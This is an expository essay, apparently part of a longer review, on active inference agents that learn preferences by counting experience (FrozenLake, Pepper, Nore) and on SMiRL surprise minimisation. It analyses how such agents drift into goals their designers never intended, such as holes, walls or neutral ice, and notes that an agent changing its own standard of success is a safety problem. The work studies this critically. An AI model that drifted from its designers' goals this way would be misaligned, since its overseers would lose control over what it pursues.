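*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that explaining behaviour requires two kinds of mental state. Belief-like states track what is probable, and desire-like states track what is valuable. When a state doesn't fit the world, an agent does well to revise the state if it is belief-like and to change the world if it is desire-like. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

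Yon and colleagues criticise models in which a single prediction represents both what an agent believes and what it wants. To move a hand to a mug, such a model predicts that the hand is already there and maintains this prediction until the muscles make it true. It does this by giving the prediction high precision, or weight, which leaves less weight for the senses. The model can't represent that the hand is at a person's side while the person wants it at the mug. Yet people monitor their movements and correct them halfway. Yon and colleagues also cite drug addiction, where some people expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel compelled to take it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for models of speech.

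Defenders of the theory have several replies. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) develops the idea that some predictions, which it calls "first priors", take priority over others and so function as desires. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) answers the worry that the theory has no term for desire by distinguishing between the theory's formulations. The distinction is useful for the FrozenLake agents, which store their predictions and preferences separately. An agent with hand-written goals can be nearly certain that a plan ends in the hole and reject the plan for that reason.

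A preference distribution learned by counting has both directions of fit. The agent revises it to match the world, as it would a belief, and then acts to make the world match it, as it would with a desire.

An agent can keep several sets of Dirichlet counts at once, and a single episode can add to all of them:

| | What the agent counts | What the counts affect |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Which outcomes each latent state produces, and which state follows each action | Where the agent thinks a plan will lead |
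| Preferences | Outcomes or states, however they came about | Which outcomes the agent plans towards |
| Habits | Plans the agent has carried out | Which plans the agent favours, wherever they lead |

Agents that learn about reward usually update only their predictions. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common approach in which the designer fixes the agent's preferences over outcomes, including its preference for reward, and the agent learns where the reward is by counting how often each latent state produces each outcome. After falling into the hole nine times, this agent would be better at avoiding it.

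Habits are easier to confuse with learned preferences, because both grow with repetition. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues compare their rule for counting preferences to Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between neurons strengthen with use. Chen, Benrimoh and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*, used the same kind of counting for habits in a simulated mouse. The mouse runs through a maze that forks twice and has a reward at one of its four ends. Of its seven plans, four lead to the ends and three stop short. Its preference for reward over punishment is fixed. After each run, the mouse adds to every plan's count the probability that it was following that plan. The counts then enter its choice of plan:

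P(π) = softmax( h(π) − F(π) − γ G(π) )

Here h(π) is the habit term, the expected log probability of the plan according to the counts. F(π) measures how badly the plan explains what the mouse has observed so far, and γG(π) is expected free energy weighted by precision, as before. The habit term raises a plan's probability no matter what the plan leads to.

Chen and colleagues trained one mouse for 32 simulated days, with eight runs a day and the reward always on the left. Between days, a procedure compared and averaged alternative versions of the counts. The counts settled near 32 for each of the two useful plans and near 7 for plans the mouse seldom used, which gives each useful plan a head start of about 1.6 nats, or nearly five to one. The researchers then tested the mouse with ambiguous cues that were correct only 65% of the time. With the reward still on the left, the mouse succeeded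 in 89% of runs, compared with about 60% for an untrained mouse. When they moved the reward to the right, the trained mouse succeeded once in 512 attempts.

The mouse preferred the reward throughout. Someone who watched only its behaviour might conclude that it liked the left side of the maze or no longer cared about the reward. Inferring preferences from outcomes can lead to the same mistake. If the mouse had also been learning its preferences by counting outcomes, each punishment would have increased its preference for punishment.

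### Why preferences normally stay outside the model

A generative model already contains a distribution over outcomes. For each outcome, it multiplies the probability of the outcome in each latent state by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

P(o) = Σ P(o|s) P(s)

An outcome's marginal likelihood is how probable the agent considers it overall. Some older papers treated this probability as the agent's preference for the outcome. Champion and colleagues quote one from 2019, by Thomas Parr and Karl Friston, that equates preferred outcomes with the model's marginal likelihood and likens the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs.

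These are usually different distributions, as Champion and colleagues warned. A later revision of their paper works out what happens when a derivation mixes the two. Write T for the target distribution, which describes the states and outcomes the agent wants. Suppose that T agrees with the model about how probable each outcome is in each state, and also about how probable each state is given an outcome. Bayes' theorem then gives, for every state:

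P(o|s) P(s) / P(o) = P(o|s) T(s) / T(o)

P(o|s) cancels, which leaves P(s) proportional to T(s). Both distributions sum to one, so they are equal. The agent would want to be in each state exactly as often as it already expects to be, so it could not have a goal. Champion and colleagues write that the theory "folds in on itself", though they add that more recent presentations avoid this.

They therefore treat the target as a separate distribution, outside the generative model. It keeps one link to the model, which is that each state must produce outcomes with the same probabilities in both. This link limits which preferences over outcomes are possible:

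T(o) = Σ P(o|s) T(s)

For example, suppose there are two states and two outcomes. State 1 produces outcome 1 with probability 0.6, and state 2 produces it with probability 0.4. If a designer wants the agent to see outcome 1 80% of the time, that preference can't be met, because even an agent that never leaves state 1 will see it only 60% of the time. Solving for the state probabilities that would produce 80% gives 2 for state 1 and −1 for state 2, which aren't valid probabilities. Only preferences between 40% and 60% for outcome 1 are compatible with these states. If each state produced its own outcome with certainty, any preference would be compatible.

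An agent with incompatible preferences can still plan, and Champion and colleagues stress that working implementations exist. However, the versions of expected free energy that use outcomes no longer have a neat mathematical connection to those that use states.

### When the same outcomes feed both

Champion and colleagues leave open whether preferences learned with Dirichlet counts would be compatible with the agent's model. Under the counting rule, they should become compatible in the long run if the model is accurate, though they may not be early on. With an accurate model, the share of time in which the agent sees each outcome is a mixture of the P(o|s) values, weighted by the time it spends in each state, as the equation requires. But in the example with two states, an agent that starts with counts of 1 and 1 and sees outcome 1 once will have a mean preference of 67% for it, which is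 already outside the permitted range.

The limit is tighter for an agent that is learning its model at the same time. In the FrozenLake study, the starting counts are all 5, so the model initially gives each of the three scores a probability of one third in every latent state. The only compatible preference is then also one third each. Suppose the agent falls n times in the same latent state and counts only its final scores. The model's probability of the hole in that state becomes (5+n)/(15+n), while the preference for the hole becomes (1+n)/(3+n). After five falls, these are 50% and 75%. However many more times the agent falls, its preference for the hole stays higher than the probability of the hole in any state of its model.

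Preferences affect what an agent learns even when they are not part of the learning rule. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes simulated agents with bodily needs, such as hunger and thirst. An agent whose preferences commit it to relieving one need visits a narrower range of bodily states, and its model of the states it seldom visits stays close to its starting values. When an agent learns its preferences from outcomes, its experience also shapes its preferences, and the two can reinforce each other.

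The agent still keeps two separate sets of counts, and the separation matters when it plans. It can predict that one plan leads to the Frisbee and another to the hole, and choose between them according to its preferences. But its goal is no longer independent of its record of what happened. Champion and colleagues allow that the target and the marginal likelihood could coincide in a system that has reached a steady state, but they keep the two apart because agents are not always in one. An agent that falls into the hole in every episode and adds each outcome to its preference counts is approaching that state.

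Learning preferences from what happened removes a useful warning sign. Risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, normally shows how far an agent is from getting what its designer intended. With the hand-written preferences of +4 and −4 nats, an agent that is certain to end in the hole has a risk of 8.0 nats, no matter how often it has fallen before. If the agent instead learns its preferences starting from flat counts, the same certainty carries a risk of 1.10 nats before the first fall, 0.18 after nine falls and 0.02 after ninety-nine. The risk falls because the agent's preferences have moved to match its results, which haven't improved.

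### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

Sajid and colleagues tested learned preferences on their nine-tile lake, with the Frisbee in a single location. They switched on one kind of learning at a time, starting with counts of 5 for the model and 1 for the preferences.

Sajid and colleagues began by removing all preferences, so that the agent could learn only which outcomes its latent states produced. In 15 runs, it explored. In the episode they illustrate, it walks from tile 1 to tiles 2, 3 and 6 without revisiting any, and it takes new routes in the next four episodes. They contrast this with choosing actions at random. The exploration would probably end eventually, since they expect a similar agent to stop behaving purposefully once it has little left to learn.

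Next, Sajid and colleagues let the agent learn its preferences but not its model, with ten runs for each of two kinds of outcome. Agents that repeatedly fell into the hole came to prefer holes, and agents that repeatedly acquired the Frisbee came to prefer Frisbees. They phrase the hole-seeking agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They report the two kinds of run separately, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent left to itself would develop each preference.

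The hole gets so many counts partly because it is absorbing, so an agent that enters it can't leave. In the written description of the game, an episode ends at the hole or the Frisbee, but in the diagrams of these runs, the agent stays there and keeps observing the same outcome until step 15. It starts on tile 1 at step 1 and reaches the hole at step 4, so a single fall produces twelve observations of the hole and three of a neutral score.

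That difference could determine what the agent prefers, because counting every time step favours whatever the agent gets stuck in. Suppose that every observation adds one to a single set of counts. If the agent stays in the hole until step 15, one episode leaves it with counts of 1 for the goal, 13 for the hole and 4 for neutral, which gives a 72% preference for the hole. If the episode ends on arrival, the counts are 1, 2 and 4, so the agent prefers the neutral score and the hole gets only 29%.

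The agents in the experiment learned a separate preference for each time step. If five identical episodes each add one count per step, the neutral score leads by six to one at steps 1 to 3, and the hole leads by six to one from step 4 onwards. That is only 1.79 nats at any one step, but an agent adds up its expected free energy over all the steps of a plan. A plan that enters the hole at step 4 therefore beats one that reaches the Frisbee at step 4 by 12 × 1.79, or 21.5 nats. (A hand-written difference of 8 nats would add up in the same way, to 96.)

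The agent learned to prefer ice during the first three steps only because the hole is three moves from the start. It learned to prefer both the hole and a particular time for entering it. If someone put the trained agent on tile 5, right next to the hole, its preferences would favour waiting on the ice until step 4 and only then stepping in.

In the last ten runs, the agent learned both its model and its preferences. At first, its uncertainty about the model made every location worth visiting, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. The paper is inconsistent about this result. It says the agent learned to hide in holes, but then describes the learned preferences as safe ice for three steps followed by the goal. Under either description, the agent had settled on one destination within five trials, while the agent without preferences was still taking new routes in its fifth episode.

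Sajid and colleagues present their small simulations as illustrations of the concepts. For the runs with learned preferences, they give example routes and charts of the counts but do not report how much the runs varied. The results still show that the same agent, with the same learning rule and the same flat start, can acquire opposite goals in the same lake.

### Success by whose standard

By Sajid and colleagues' definition, an active inference agent succeeds if it can learn a consistent set of behaviours and maintain it over time by minimising free energy. Its ultimate goal is to "maintain a coherent phenotype and persist over time", where a phenotype is the set of traits that makes a creature what it is. The hole-seeker succeeds because it reliably goes to its hole. On this view, whether an outcome is rewarding depends on the agent and not on the environment, so the agent's preferences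 don't have to match those of the game's designer.

This is a reasonable way to describe animals. A biologist who discovers a creature that lives in holes doesn't conclude that it was trying to get somewhere else and failed. But the creature's ancestors survived in their holes, while the FrozenLake agent continues after a fall only because the program puts it back on tile 1. If a fall destroyed the agent, it would have no second episode in which to act on its new preference.

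The standard is also too easy to meet to help a designer much. The hole-seeker and the Frisbee-seeker both meet it, and so would an agent that learned to walk in circles on the ice, as long as it kept walking. A designer who wants an agent to fetch the Frisbee needs a standard that some stable, self-consistent agents fail.

Sajid and colleagues partly accept this, writing that if the problem is to maximise a reward specified in advance, it is clearly undesirable for agents to develop "ulterior motives". A designer can prevent this by writing the agent's preferences in by hand, but that requires specifying the goal, which learning preferences was meant to avoid. If the agent learns its preferences instead, the designer no longer decides the goal.

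### Sour grapes

The political philosopher Jon Elster examined a human version of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox that fails to reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, meaning that they adjust to what is available through a process that the person neither chooses nor notices. He was criticizing the utilitarian idea that society should aim to satisfy people's wants. If people have stopped wanting what they can't have, the satisfaction of their wants is weak evidence that their society's arrangements are good for them.

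The hole-seeker's satisfaction is just as uninformative, because its outcomes would have matched its preferences closely wherever it had spent its time.

The comparison isn't exact, because the fox wanted the grapes to begin with. An agent with flat counts never preferred the Frisbee, and the Frisbee was never out of its reach. A closer parallel would be an agent whose designer gives it starting counts of 10 for the goal, 1 for the hole and 1 for neutral. After nine falls, this agent is indifferent between the hole and the goal, and after the tenth it prefers the hole. It has lost the preference its designer intended, even though it has learned nothing bad about the Frisbee.

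Elster also suggests a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the city because of that experience, should still prefer it after moving back to the country. A merely adaptive preference would reverse with each move. Preferences learned by counting are adaptive by this test. If someone carried the agent with counts of 1, 10 and 1 to the Frisbee ten times, it would come to prefer the Frisbee, and two more falls would make it prefer the hole again.

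A person can fall into a hole once, find it unpleasant and avoid holes from then on. The counting agent can't learn to avoid holes from any number of falls, because it records only how often each outcome occurred, not whether it was good or bad. In reinforcement learning, the reward supplies that information.

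## Confidence, change and exploration: the Pepper experiments

When the agents on the nine-tile lake learned both their model and their preferences, they settled on one destination within five trials. Their lake never changed, so nothing disrupted the counts. In 2021, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tried the same kind of learning with an agent called Pepper (from "preference learning mechanism"), in a larger lake that could change during a crossing. Pepper agents kept to a small area when the lake stayed the same. They explored most when it changed at a moderate rate, and again favoured particular places when it changed at every step.

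### A world model without a task

Pepper's preferences build on a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see next. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues built it from Dreamer V2, a published design with freely available code. One part of the network keeps a memory of past states and actions. Another part uses this memory to predict the current latent state before the new image arrives. The network then uses the image to correct that prediction, and redraws the image from the corrected state. Training makes the redrawn images more accurate and narrows the gap between predicted and corrected states.

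The network needs varied experience to learn from, so a method called Plan2Explore rewards the agent for exploring during training. Several small networks each try to predict the same thing, and the agent earns more reward where their predictions differ, since disagreement marks the parts of the world it doesn't yet understand. This reward is intrinsic, which means that the agent computes it itself rather than receiving it from the game. "Reward-free" in the title of the Pepper paper means only that there was no reward for doing a task. The agent had already been trained at length to seek out novelty before the preference experiments began.

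After training, the researchers froze the network so that only the preferences could change. This makes the experiment much easier to interpret than the one on the nine-tile lake, where an agent might settle down because its preferences had grown or because it had run out of things to learn. Pepper's planner still gives a bonus for novelty, but the networks behind the bonus no longer learn, so visiting a place doesn't bring their predictions closer together and the bonus doesn't wear off. If a Pepper agent in an unchanging lake stops exploring, the cause is almost certainly its preferences.

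The drawback is that a frozen model can learn about a changed lake only from its memory and the latest image. The experiments therefore show how preferences develop in an agent that has finished learning about the world, which few agents outside a laboratory have done.

### Two loops

Preference learning in Pepper consists of one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the agent plays an episode with its preferences fixed. At each step it imagines where various plans would lead, scores them and takes an action. The score is a version of expected free energy with preferences over latent states in place of outcomes:

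G(π) = E( H(o|s) ) + D( Q(s|π) ‖ P(s|C) ) − novelty

The ambiguity term is unchanged, and the risk term now compares latent states instead of outcomes. The novelty term is a bonus for plans that would inform the agent about its model. Pepper approximates this bonus by the disagreement among the small networks.

In the outer loop, which runs once per episode, the agent adds the episode's states to its Dirichlet counts and draws its preferences for the next episode from the updated counts. Its preferences do not change during an episode.

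Oddly, the counts for latent states use the state that the world model predicted, rather than the one it inferred after the observation. If the model predicts that a step to the right leads to open ice, but the step leads to a hole, the count for open ice goes up. With a well-trained model in a familiar lake, the predicted and inferred states should mostly agree, so the difference hardly matters. It could matter a good deal in a lake that changes without warning, because the agent would then be counting the states it expected instead of the ones it reached.

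The balance between preferences and novelty also depends on units. Log preferences are measured in nats and grow as counts accumulate, while disagreement among networks is a variance whose size depends on the result of training. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that the parts of an active inference objective can have different scales, and that weighting them differently can change behaviour. An agent with the same rule for learning preferences but a novelty bonus ten times larger would take longer to settle down.

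### A lake that won't keep still

The main experiment used a FrozenLake of 16 by 16 tiles. Ten agents each played 50 episodes of 50 steps, and their world model had 64 latent categories to count. The researchers varied the volatility by changing the map every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps, or never. If each episode starts on a fresh map, the agent meets one, two, three, five or fifty maps per episode, from the lowest volatility to the highest. The paper labels these settings as percentages, with 50% in the middle and 100% for a new map at every step. The last setting changes the map ten times as often as the one before it, so the settings are less evenly spaced than their labels suggest.

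To measure exploration, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues compared the paths that an agent took in different episodes, using the Hausdorff distance. For each position on path A, find the nearest position on path B, and then take the largest of these distances:

H(A, B) = max over a in A of ( min over b in B of distance(a, b) )

Suppose the agent walks along a row from column 1 to column 10 in one episode and turns back at column 4 in another. The point on the longer path farthest from the shorter one is column 10, six tiles from column 4, so the distance is 6. (Measured from the shorter path to the longer one, it is 0, because every tile on the shorter path is also on the longer one. The usual definition takes the larger figure.) If the agent repeats the same path in every episode, the distance is 0. A large distance means that the agent went somewhere new.

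Across the five settings, exploration rose with volatility and then fell. In the static lake, the agents' movement was restricted and repetitive. Exploration was highest at 50% volatility, when the map changed every 20 steps. At 100%, it fell, and the agents went back and forth between two preferred places.

The left-hand side of the curve is what one would expect from counting. In a made-up example, each category's count starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every step the agent spends there. An agent in a static lake spends 40 steps of every episode in one latent category and one step in each of ten others. After 50 episodes, the favourite has a count of 2,001, the ten others have 51 each, and the 53 categories it never visited still have 1. The favourite gets 78% of the preference. Its log preference is 3.7 nats higher than that of each of the ten others and 7.6 nats higher than that of each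 unvisited category, so the agent will need a large novelty bonus to go anywhere else.

Now suppose that the lake keeps changing and pushes the agent around so much that it visits all 64 categories equally often. Each category ends up with a count of about 40 and 1.6% of the preference. The agent doesn't prefer any state over another, so it chooses between plans based only on novelty and ambiguity. The entropy of its preferences is 4.2 nats, the highest possible with 64 categories, compared with 1.1 nats for the agent in the static lake.

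Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute the exploration to "perpetual preference uncertainty". That phrase can mislead, because both imaginary agents have a total count of 2,564. The second has as much evidence as the first, and has learned to like everything about equally. A Pepper agent draws its preferences at random from its counts, and these draws vary less as evidence accumulates. With 64 starting counts of 1, the preference for a given category varies from draw to draw by about 1.5 percentage points around its mean of 1.6%, so some categories will look much better than others by chance. After 2,500 evenly spread observations, the variation is only 0.2 points. Random draws can therefore drive exploration in the early episodes, but later it continues because the preferences are flat.

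The right-hand side of the curve is harder to explain. Agents given a new map at every step acquired two favourites, though they should have had the flattest preferences and explored the most if more change means flatter preferences. This may be because the method counts predicted states. When the next map is unrelated to the present one, the network has little information to predict from, and it may make the same few predictions whatever the agent does. The counts would then concentrate in those few categories. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment doesn't separate it from others. But the result does show that more volatility doesn't always make an agent more curious.

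### Counting kinds of tile

Pepper can also learn preferences over outcomes. In this version, the agent counts how often it is on a tile of each reward category, such as neutral ice, a hole or a goal. The game has these categories, but the agent gets no reward from them. The agent's preferences drifted towards neutral tiles, which were the most common.

The learned preference for neutral ice is unsurprising. If 45 of the 50 steps in an episode are on neutral ice, each episode adds 45 to the neutral count and 5 to all the other counts combined, so the preference for neutral ice approaches 90%. The count for the goal tile can't catch up unless the agent already has some reason to stay there.

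Whether a changing world keeps preferences loose also depends on what the agent counts. Rearranging the map breaks the link between a place and what the agent finds there, which can flatten preferences about places. But it doesn't change the proportion of neutral ice if each new map has the same mix of tiles. So in a changing lake, an agent could remain open about where to go while growing steadily more attached to neutral ice.

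This version is arguably the more worrying of the two for a designer who hoped that the agent would find the goal. Its categories are ones a person can read, and they include the thing the game is about, yet the agent still learned to prefer the background.

### Agents that looked at walls

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues also put three Pepper agents in TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room that they see from the inside. The agents came to prefer looking at grey walls and stayed beside them.

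Several things about the agent would favour walls, even though nothing about the room made them valuable. In a closed room, wall fills much of the view in most directions, so the agent sees a lot of it from the start. When the agent is right up against a wall, a small turn or a blocked step forward barely changes what it sees, so a single approach can add many counts in a row to one category. (The hole on the nine-tile lake gained its counts in a similar way.) Plain grey is also easy to predict, which keeps ambiguity low. The preference can then strengthen itself, because each time the agent looks at walls, it adds to the counts that lead it to return to them.

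The wall-watchers are the paper's most useful result for anyone thinking about real applications, even though there were only three of them. On a grid, a person can look at a map of the agent's path and make up a story about why it likes a certain corner. It is harder to do that for a preference for grey walls, which is plainly a by-product of what the camera sees most. A robot that learned its preferences from its own camera would be subject to the same effect, and a household robot's camera sees a lot of floor.

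### Forgetting after five episodes

Under the plain rule, agents never lose their counts. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested a variant that forgets after five episodes, again with five agents. These agents explored more steadily than those with unlimited memory.

A short memory limits how strong preferences can become and, more importantly, lets them reverse faster. With 50 steps per episode, five episodes supply at most 250 observations, so if the starting counts are 1, no state can lead an unvisited one by more than 5.5 nats. With 50 episodes, the limit is 7.8 nats. If an agent spends 40 episodes in one part of the lake and then moves to another, it needs another 40 episodes there to bring the two level if it remembers everything. If it remembers only its last five episodes, the new place is ahead after three.

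The decay of old counts in *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* applies to an agent's beliefs about the world. Forgetting a preference is riskier than forgetting a belief, because an agent that forgets where the holes are can look again, while one that forgets what it wanted has nothing outside itself to check against. Its next preference will come from wherever it happens to spend the next few episodes. The variant explored more, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the agent is for.

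### Preferences that refuse to settle

A year later, members of the same group tried a different learning rule in an agent called Nore (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2022, *Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention*). Nore uses the same kind of frozen world model as Pepper and no task reward. They compare Pepper's rule to the mere-exposure effect, where people come to like things they have seen often. Nore's rule is inspired by the theory that people can also come to prefer the things they attend to.

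After each episode, Nore keeps a random 30% of what it experienced and shuffles this together with imagined experiences, in which an exploratory planner goes looking for states that the agent hasn't met. A small neural network picks out parts of this mixture and turns them into an update, w. The new preferences are then:

new preferences = β × old preferences + α × w

Here α is a learning rate and β is the fraction of the old preferences kept at each update. With a β of 0.8, for example, a preference would keep about a third of its original weight after five updates, so the agent forgets gradually.

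In a static lake, as their rules suggest, Pepper's preferences settled on what it had already experienced, while Nore's kept changing until the last episode, with new ones still appearing. Nore explored more at 50% and 75% volatility. At 100%, Pepper again developed two favourites, but Nore did not.

This last comparison narrows the possible explanations for the right-hand side of the curve. Both agents had the same kind of world model and the same ever-changing lake, so the two favourites must be due at least partly to Pepper's counting.

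The researchers trained the network that produces Nore's preferences to maximise their entropy, which means making them as flat as possible. An agent with flat preferences explores, so Nore's exploration is less surprising than it may appear. It shows that a designer can keep an agent exploring by training it against strong preferences. It doesn't show that attention leads an agent to wiser preferences, and the static lake had no standard for judging which preferences were wiser.

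Differences in starting position also complicate this comparison. The agent began every episode at the same location in the static setting, but at varying locations in the volatile ones. Two paths with different starting points will usually have a larger Hausdorff distance than two with the same one, even if the agent barely moves. Some of the apparent rise in exploration between the static lake and the changing ones may therefore come from the starting positions. The fall in exploration between the 50% and 100% settings can't, because the starting positions varied in both. The evidence is therefore stronger for the fall, which is the surprising half of the inverted U, than for the expected rise.

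The Hausdorff distance also has limitations. An agent that covered the entire lake by the same route every time would score zero, as would an agent that never left its starting tile. One walk to a far corner counts as much as a thorough search of everything on the way. The measure also records only positions, so it doesn't capture looking around while standing still, which is roughly what the TileWorld agents ended up doing.

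### How much weight the results can bear

The experiments used ten, three and five agents. Such small numbers can show that a behaviour is possible, but not reliably how common it is. If all three agents in a group behave the same way, the true share of agents that would do so could still be as low as 37%, by the usual 95% standard. The figure is 55% for five agents and 74% for ten. Establishing an inverted U takes larger groups, because its shape depends on differences between neighbouring groups.

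A more basic problem is that the agents had no task to succeed or fail at, and there was no person whose purposes their learned preferences could serve or frustrate. The researchers could measure only whether an agent repeated itself and how concentrated its preferences were. Descriptions of the work nevertheless use the language of success. For example, a 2022 invited talk listed by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, presents the objective with learned preferences as a way to deal "appropriately" with volatile environments. But nothing in the lake makes one response to a new map more appropriate than another, so we can't tell whether an agent that kept exploring was showing healthy flexibility or was just lost.

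The network learned its 64 latent categories during training to help it redraw images, and no designer chose or named them. Two places that look alike may share a category, so an agent that learns to prefer one will also prefer the other. Retraining the network could produce a different set, in which case category 17 in one agent would have no particular relation to category 17 in another. The counts therefore can't simply be averaged across agents or copied from an agent that turned out well to a new one with its own network. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues warn that designers give up some control when agents learn preferences this way.

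The experiments show, at a small scale, that the counting rule still leads agents to settle into learned preferences when it is applied on top of a neural network. The nine-tile study by Sajid and colleagues left open whether this would happen only when someone had laid out every state by hand. Pepper agents settled even though their categories came from a neural network and their novelty bonus never wore off.

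### Since Pepper

The group's 2022 book chapter, *Active inference preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, studies these agents again in a modified FrozenLake, with a fixed world model and no outside reward. The results are broadly the same: agents develop confident preferences in a static lake, but in a volatile one their preferences stay uncertain and they explore. However, the chapter claims adaptive behaviour only "under appropriate levels of volatility", which fits an inverted U better than the original paper's abstract does.

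The chapter explains adaptive behaviour with the example of someone who wears a raincoat in the rain and takes it off indoors. This comparison makes the agents look more adaptive than they are. After a month of rain without a coat, an agent that learned its preferences by counting what it experienced would come to prefer being soaked.

More recent papers also use learned or changing preferences, but derive them from something other than the agent's record of where it has been. In *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026), preferences change as new data come in. A separate learning program computes the new preferences from the agent's observations, beliefs and last action, and passes them to the agent, whose own model does not change. *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (2026) is less like Pepper.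 Its robot model is given a goal, such as an instruction in words or an image of the desired result, and predicts a sequence of preferred states leading towards it.

Two other studies come closer to testing whether strong or weak preferences help an agent, a question the Pepper experiments didn't test. Torresan and colleagues found that, on their own small grid, agents with only a final goal eventually discovered all six routes. They suggest that such agents might cope better if something blocked one of the routes, but they didn't test this, since their grid never changed. The lake in the Pepper experiments changed constantly but had no goal to reach. An experiment with both a changing environment and a goal would be a fairly obvious next step and would take few resources.

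The simulated creatures in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* at least have something at stake, because they can die. When the researchers made the creatures' preferences shift towards the most pressing bodily need, survival improved in layouts where creatures without this shift struggled. It got worse in layouts where they were already managing, probably because the shift made creatures overcommit to one need. These preferences came from a rule the researchers wrote, not from counting. The result still suggests that the value of a strong preference depends on how well the agent was doing without it, which neither the Hausdorff distance nor the entropy of the agent's preferences can measure.

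## Preferring the familiar: surprise minimisation

Pepper agents came to prefer familiar places as a side effect of counting where they had been. *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) made familiarity the whole objective. Its agents have a reward, but nobody has to specify a task. Each agent keeps a running description of the states it has visited and gets more reward the better its next state fits that description. This can be enough for an agent to learn Tetris, where the world keeps changing by itself. But if nothing happens unless the agent acts, it can score just as well by standing still.

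### How SMiRL works

During an episode, the agent fits a probability density p, with parameters θ, to the states it has seen so far. Its reward for reaching a new state is the log probability of that state under the density it had just before:

r(sₜ) = ln p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)

The agent's reward is the log probability of what it observes, and surprise is the negative of that reward. In Tetris, the agent's density model gives each square of the board its own probability of holding a block. If a square was full on nine of the ten boards so far, it adds −0.11 nats to the reward if it is full again and −2.30 if it is empty.

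The justification for this reward is a bound on entropy. Let d be the true distribution of states at time t under the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Then:

H(sₜ) = −E( ln d(sₜ) ) ≤ −E( ln p(sₜ) )

The right-hand side is the agent's average surprise. It exceeds the entropy by the divergence of d from p, which is never negative and is zero when the density is accurate. Collecting more reward therefore lowers an upper bound on the entropy of the agent's states.

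Strictly, the inequality requires a density that doesn't depend on the current episode, but SMiRL fits its density to that episode. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose one of two rooms and stays there until the episode ends. Across episodes, the entropy at each step is 0.69 nats, but within an episode the agent soon experiences almost no surprise. So the reward encourages consistency within an episode but allows the agent to settle somewhere else in the next.

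An episode runs like this:

1. The agent clears its record of visited states and observes where it is.
2. The policy chooses an action based on the current state, the density's parameters and the number of steps so far.
3. The environment produces a new state, and the agent calculates its reward from the existing density.
4. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the density, choosing the parameters that make the recorded states most probable. This is maximum likelihood.
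5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode ends.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the stored experience to improve the policy.

### SMiRL and counting compared

| | Counting, as in Pepper | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | A Dirichlet posterior that includes starting counts | A single best-fitting density |
| How long it lasts | From one episode to the next | One episode |
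| When preferences change | Between episodes | After every step |
| What the agent plans with | Preferences that it treats as fixed | The density's current parameters, which the policy can learn to influence |
| Bonus for new information | Yes | No, unless the designer adds one |

Maximum likelihood is the more extreme way to learn from a short history because it has no starting counts to soften the result. If an agent had observed only a single hole, any other outcome would be infinitely surprising. But SMiRL discards this estimate when the next episode begins, so its preferences can't build up over hundreds of episodes. Its policy carries over, however, and may lead it back to the same places.

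A designer can also put states into the record before the episode starts, which has much the same effect as giving a Dirichlet agent larger starting counts. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris record with an image of a box or a checkerboard, the agent built boards that resembled the image.

SMiRL maximises average log probability, which is only one part of expected free energy. Its objective has no term that favours variety. An agent that has seen mostly red lights and a few green ones will choose to keep seeing red, and its density will then give red even more probability.

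Pepper and SMiRL differ most in planning. A Pepper agent doesn't take into account that its actions now will change its later preferences. SMiRL's policy takes as input the density's sufficient statistics, the few numbers that summarise the whole record (for a Gaussian, the mean, the variance and the number of states). It can therefore learn that visiting a state now will make that state more rewarding later. Deliberately changing one's own standard of success is a safety problem, but here it also makes some useful behaviour possible.

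### Building a shelter

Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but afterwards it can sit inside, where little changes.

A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose there are 15 possible states: four kinds of weather, ten stages of building and the finished interior. To avoid infinite surprise, the density starts with one imaginary sighting of each state. A robot that stays outside for 100 steps, while the four kinds of weather take turns, scores −172 nats in total. A robot that builds for ten steps and then stays inside for 90 scores −86. But after the first ten steps, the builder is behind, with −29.6 nats to the other robot's −24.6. It doesn't take the lead until step 26, so the shelter wouldn't be worth building in an episode of 20 steps.

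A robot that assumed its probability density would never change would have little reason to build a shelter. Before the first step, being inside is no more probable under that density than being in the rain. The shelter becomes the best place to be only because the robot goes there and stays, which makes being inside more probable.

### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two methods that seek novelty, ICM and RND. ICM rewards an agent for failing to predict what happens next. RND trains one network to copy a fixed random network and rewards the agent where the copy is poor, which is usually somewhere unfamiliar. They also compared SMiRL with an "oracle" agent that learned from the true task reward.

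The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, and each piece was made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and no longer died, matching an oracle trained to avoid dying. The novelty-seekers made increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two tasks based on the video game Doom, TakeCover and DefendTheLine, enemies throw fireballs and the score is the damage the agent takes. SMiRL learned to dodge, while the novelty-seekers again got worse with training. These results are averages over six random seeds.

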